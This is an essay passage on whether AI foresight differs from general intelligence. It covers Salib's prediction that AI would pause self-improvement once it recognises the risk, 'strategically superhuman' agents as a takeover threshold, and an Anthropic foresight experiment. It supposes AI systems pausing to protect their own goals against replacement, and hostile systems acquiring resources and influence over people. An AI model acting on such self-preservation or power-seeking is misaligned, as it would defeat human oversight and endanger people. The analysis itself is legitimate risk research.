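Salib thinks the order that starts with recognising risk is by far the most likely of the six. To improve itself deliberately, a system has to know that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them in unexpected ways, which is nearly all it needs to know to recognise the risk. Self-improvement also requires advanced skill at AI research. Alignment seems harder still, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than to build a capable system with the right goals. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody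 has solved alignment. Salib adds that the order without a pause would be likely only if alignment tended to happen without anyone trying, in which case AI might be fairly safe anyway.

The prediction assumes that AI systems improve along a single scale of general capability and so solve easier problems before harder ones. Salib acknowledges that such a scale may not exist. If foresight is partly separate from engineering skill, a system could become excellent at AI research while remaining poor at noticing where its research leads.

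Salib's argument that one ability contains the other only partly rules out the possibility that a system could explain the risk, then become able to improve itself, and only later recognise that the explanation applied to what it was doing. He notes that GPT-4 could readily explain the risk, but explaining a danger when asked is easier than noticing it in the middle of one's own project. Kant's physician, for example, could teach excellent rules and still misapply them.

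Salib predicted that AI progress would level off temporarily at roughly human ability, at least if the AI systems had any influence over it. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had seen no slowdown in any capability it could measure, and that Claude had written more than 80% of the code being added to its codebase. This doesn't refute Salib, because people still decide whether to build the next model. But systems that can explain the danger of building their own replacements are already helping to build them. They may not apply the explanation to themselves, or they may have no goals that a replacement would threaten. Training may also have made them cooperate regardless of what they conclude.

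Such a pause would also protect the system's goals rather than people's. If the system solved alignment before people did, it would resume improving itself and could still be hostile to them. The system's good foresight would give people some extra time, which would help them only if they used it.

### Where the danger starts

Discussions of AI risk often focus on artificial general intelligence. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* (2025) proposes a different milestone, "strategically superhuman" agents, which are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. This takes at least three kinds of skill: predicting people and groups, influencing them, and making plans and acquiring resources over several years. The post associates these skills with top chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

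A system could reach this level without being good at everything. For example, a system that can't physically solve a Rubik's Cube could pay someone to do it. According to the post, AI agents probably won't pose an existential risk until they are at least as good as humans at strategy, but probably will soon afterwards.

One reader objected that the threshold moves as people improve. Suppose the best human groups score 100 for strategic action and an AI agent scores 90. A few years later the agent scores 140, but people with AI advisers now score 150. The agent is far better than the earlier groups, but it still isn't strategically superhuman. If people kept improving, AI might never cross the threshold, however powerful it became. The post's author replied that the threshold can move because human abilities change anyway, but doubted that people could stay ahead this way. An AI agent could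 use most of the same tools and advisers, although it could not copy improvements to human brains.

Another reader asked whether humanity would already have lost if a small agent on a laptop, with hardly any money, were an excellent strategist. The author answered that the definition concerns action in a particular situation, so the agent counts as strategically superhuman only if it has the resources to rival the most capable human groups.

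The threshold therefore measures power as well as judgement. A mediocre strategist with an army might meet it, so Patel's objection would defeat it as a definition of intelligence. But the post's question is when people should worry, and for that purpose resources should count. Someone choosing an adviser for the town's water supply should ignore the candidates' resources.

Carlsmith is more doubtful that any threshold can be found. He says he has not heard of a capability that is both necessary and sufficient for AI to be dangerous, and he suspects that none exists.

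### Three standards for the definition

A definition is most useful if it lets us tell who has the ability before their next big decision turns out well or badly. Foresight partly meets this standard. A forecaster's record on resolved questions is a good guide to their accuracy on the next ones. Anyone can also write down the options they considered before choosing, but scoring those options is harder.

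Anthropic's researchers tried something similar. They found 129 moments when a colleague working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the person's. It preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

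The models gave their answers before seeing the outcome, as a test of foresight requires. But the researchers had picked moments when the person chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the person's choice was strong, models won only about 20% of the time. If half of a researcher's decisions were bad and half were strong, a model with the same win rates on each kind would win about 42% overall. The judge also saw where the person's choice led, but could only guess where the model's would have led.

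**Circularity.** "He succeeded because he had foresight" explains nothing if his success is the only evidence of his foresight. The claim that an agent with foresight will avoid ruining its own aims has the same weakness, because a defender can say that any agent that does ruin them must have had poor foresight. Häggström's account of goals runs a similar risk. When a biologist asked why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that ecosystems matter more, Häggström answered that a system that changed its mind would never have had paperclips as its real goal. That may be a sensible way to use the word "goal", but then no observation could count against the claim that a system keeps its real goal.

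The definition of foresight is not circular, because a judge can compare someone's options and estimates with what was available, whatever the person went on to do. Testers can keep it from becoming circular by deciding in advance what counts as a good list of options and a good estimate. But for a long plan in an unfamiliar situation, it is possible that nobody knows enough to set that standard.

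Foresight should also predict something that the other senses of "intelligence" do not. Forecasting records already do this better than reasoning tests, although part of their advantage probably comes from diligence and knowledge. Foresight should be a better guide than past success to whose advice is worth taking, because past success also depends on money and willpower.

None of these uses requires calling foresight "intelligence". Dai, Salib and Carlsmith all discuss whether a system would recognise where its actions lead, and each uses a separate term for that ability. If they had called it "intelligence", readers could easily have taken good results in mathematics as evidence about that ability.

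The prediction is still untested for AI systems. Researchers could measure how well several models with similar general scores generate options and estimate difficulty, then have each one run a simulated town for twenty years. The town's cheapest source of water would be an underground reserve that runs out after twelve years. If the measurements predicted which models changed plans before the reserve ran out, and the general scores did not, foresight would be worth measuring separately in AI systems.
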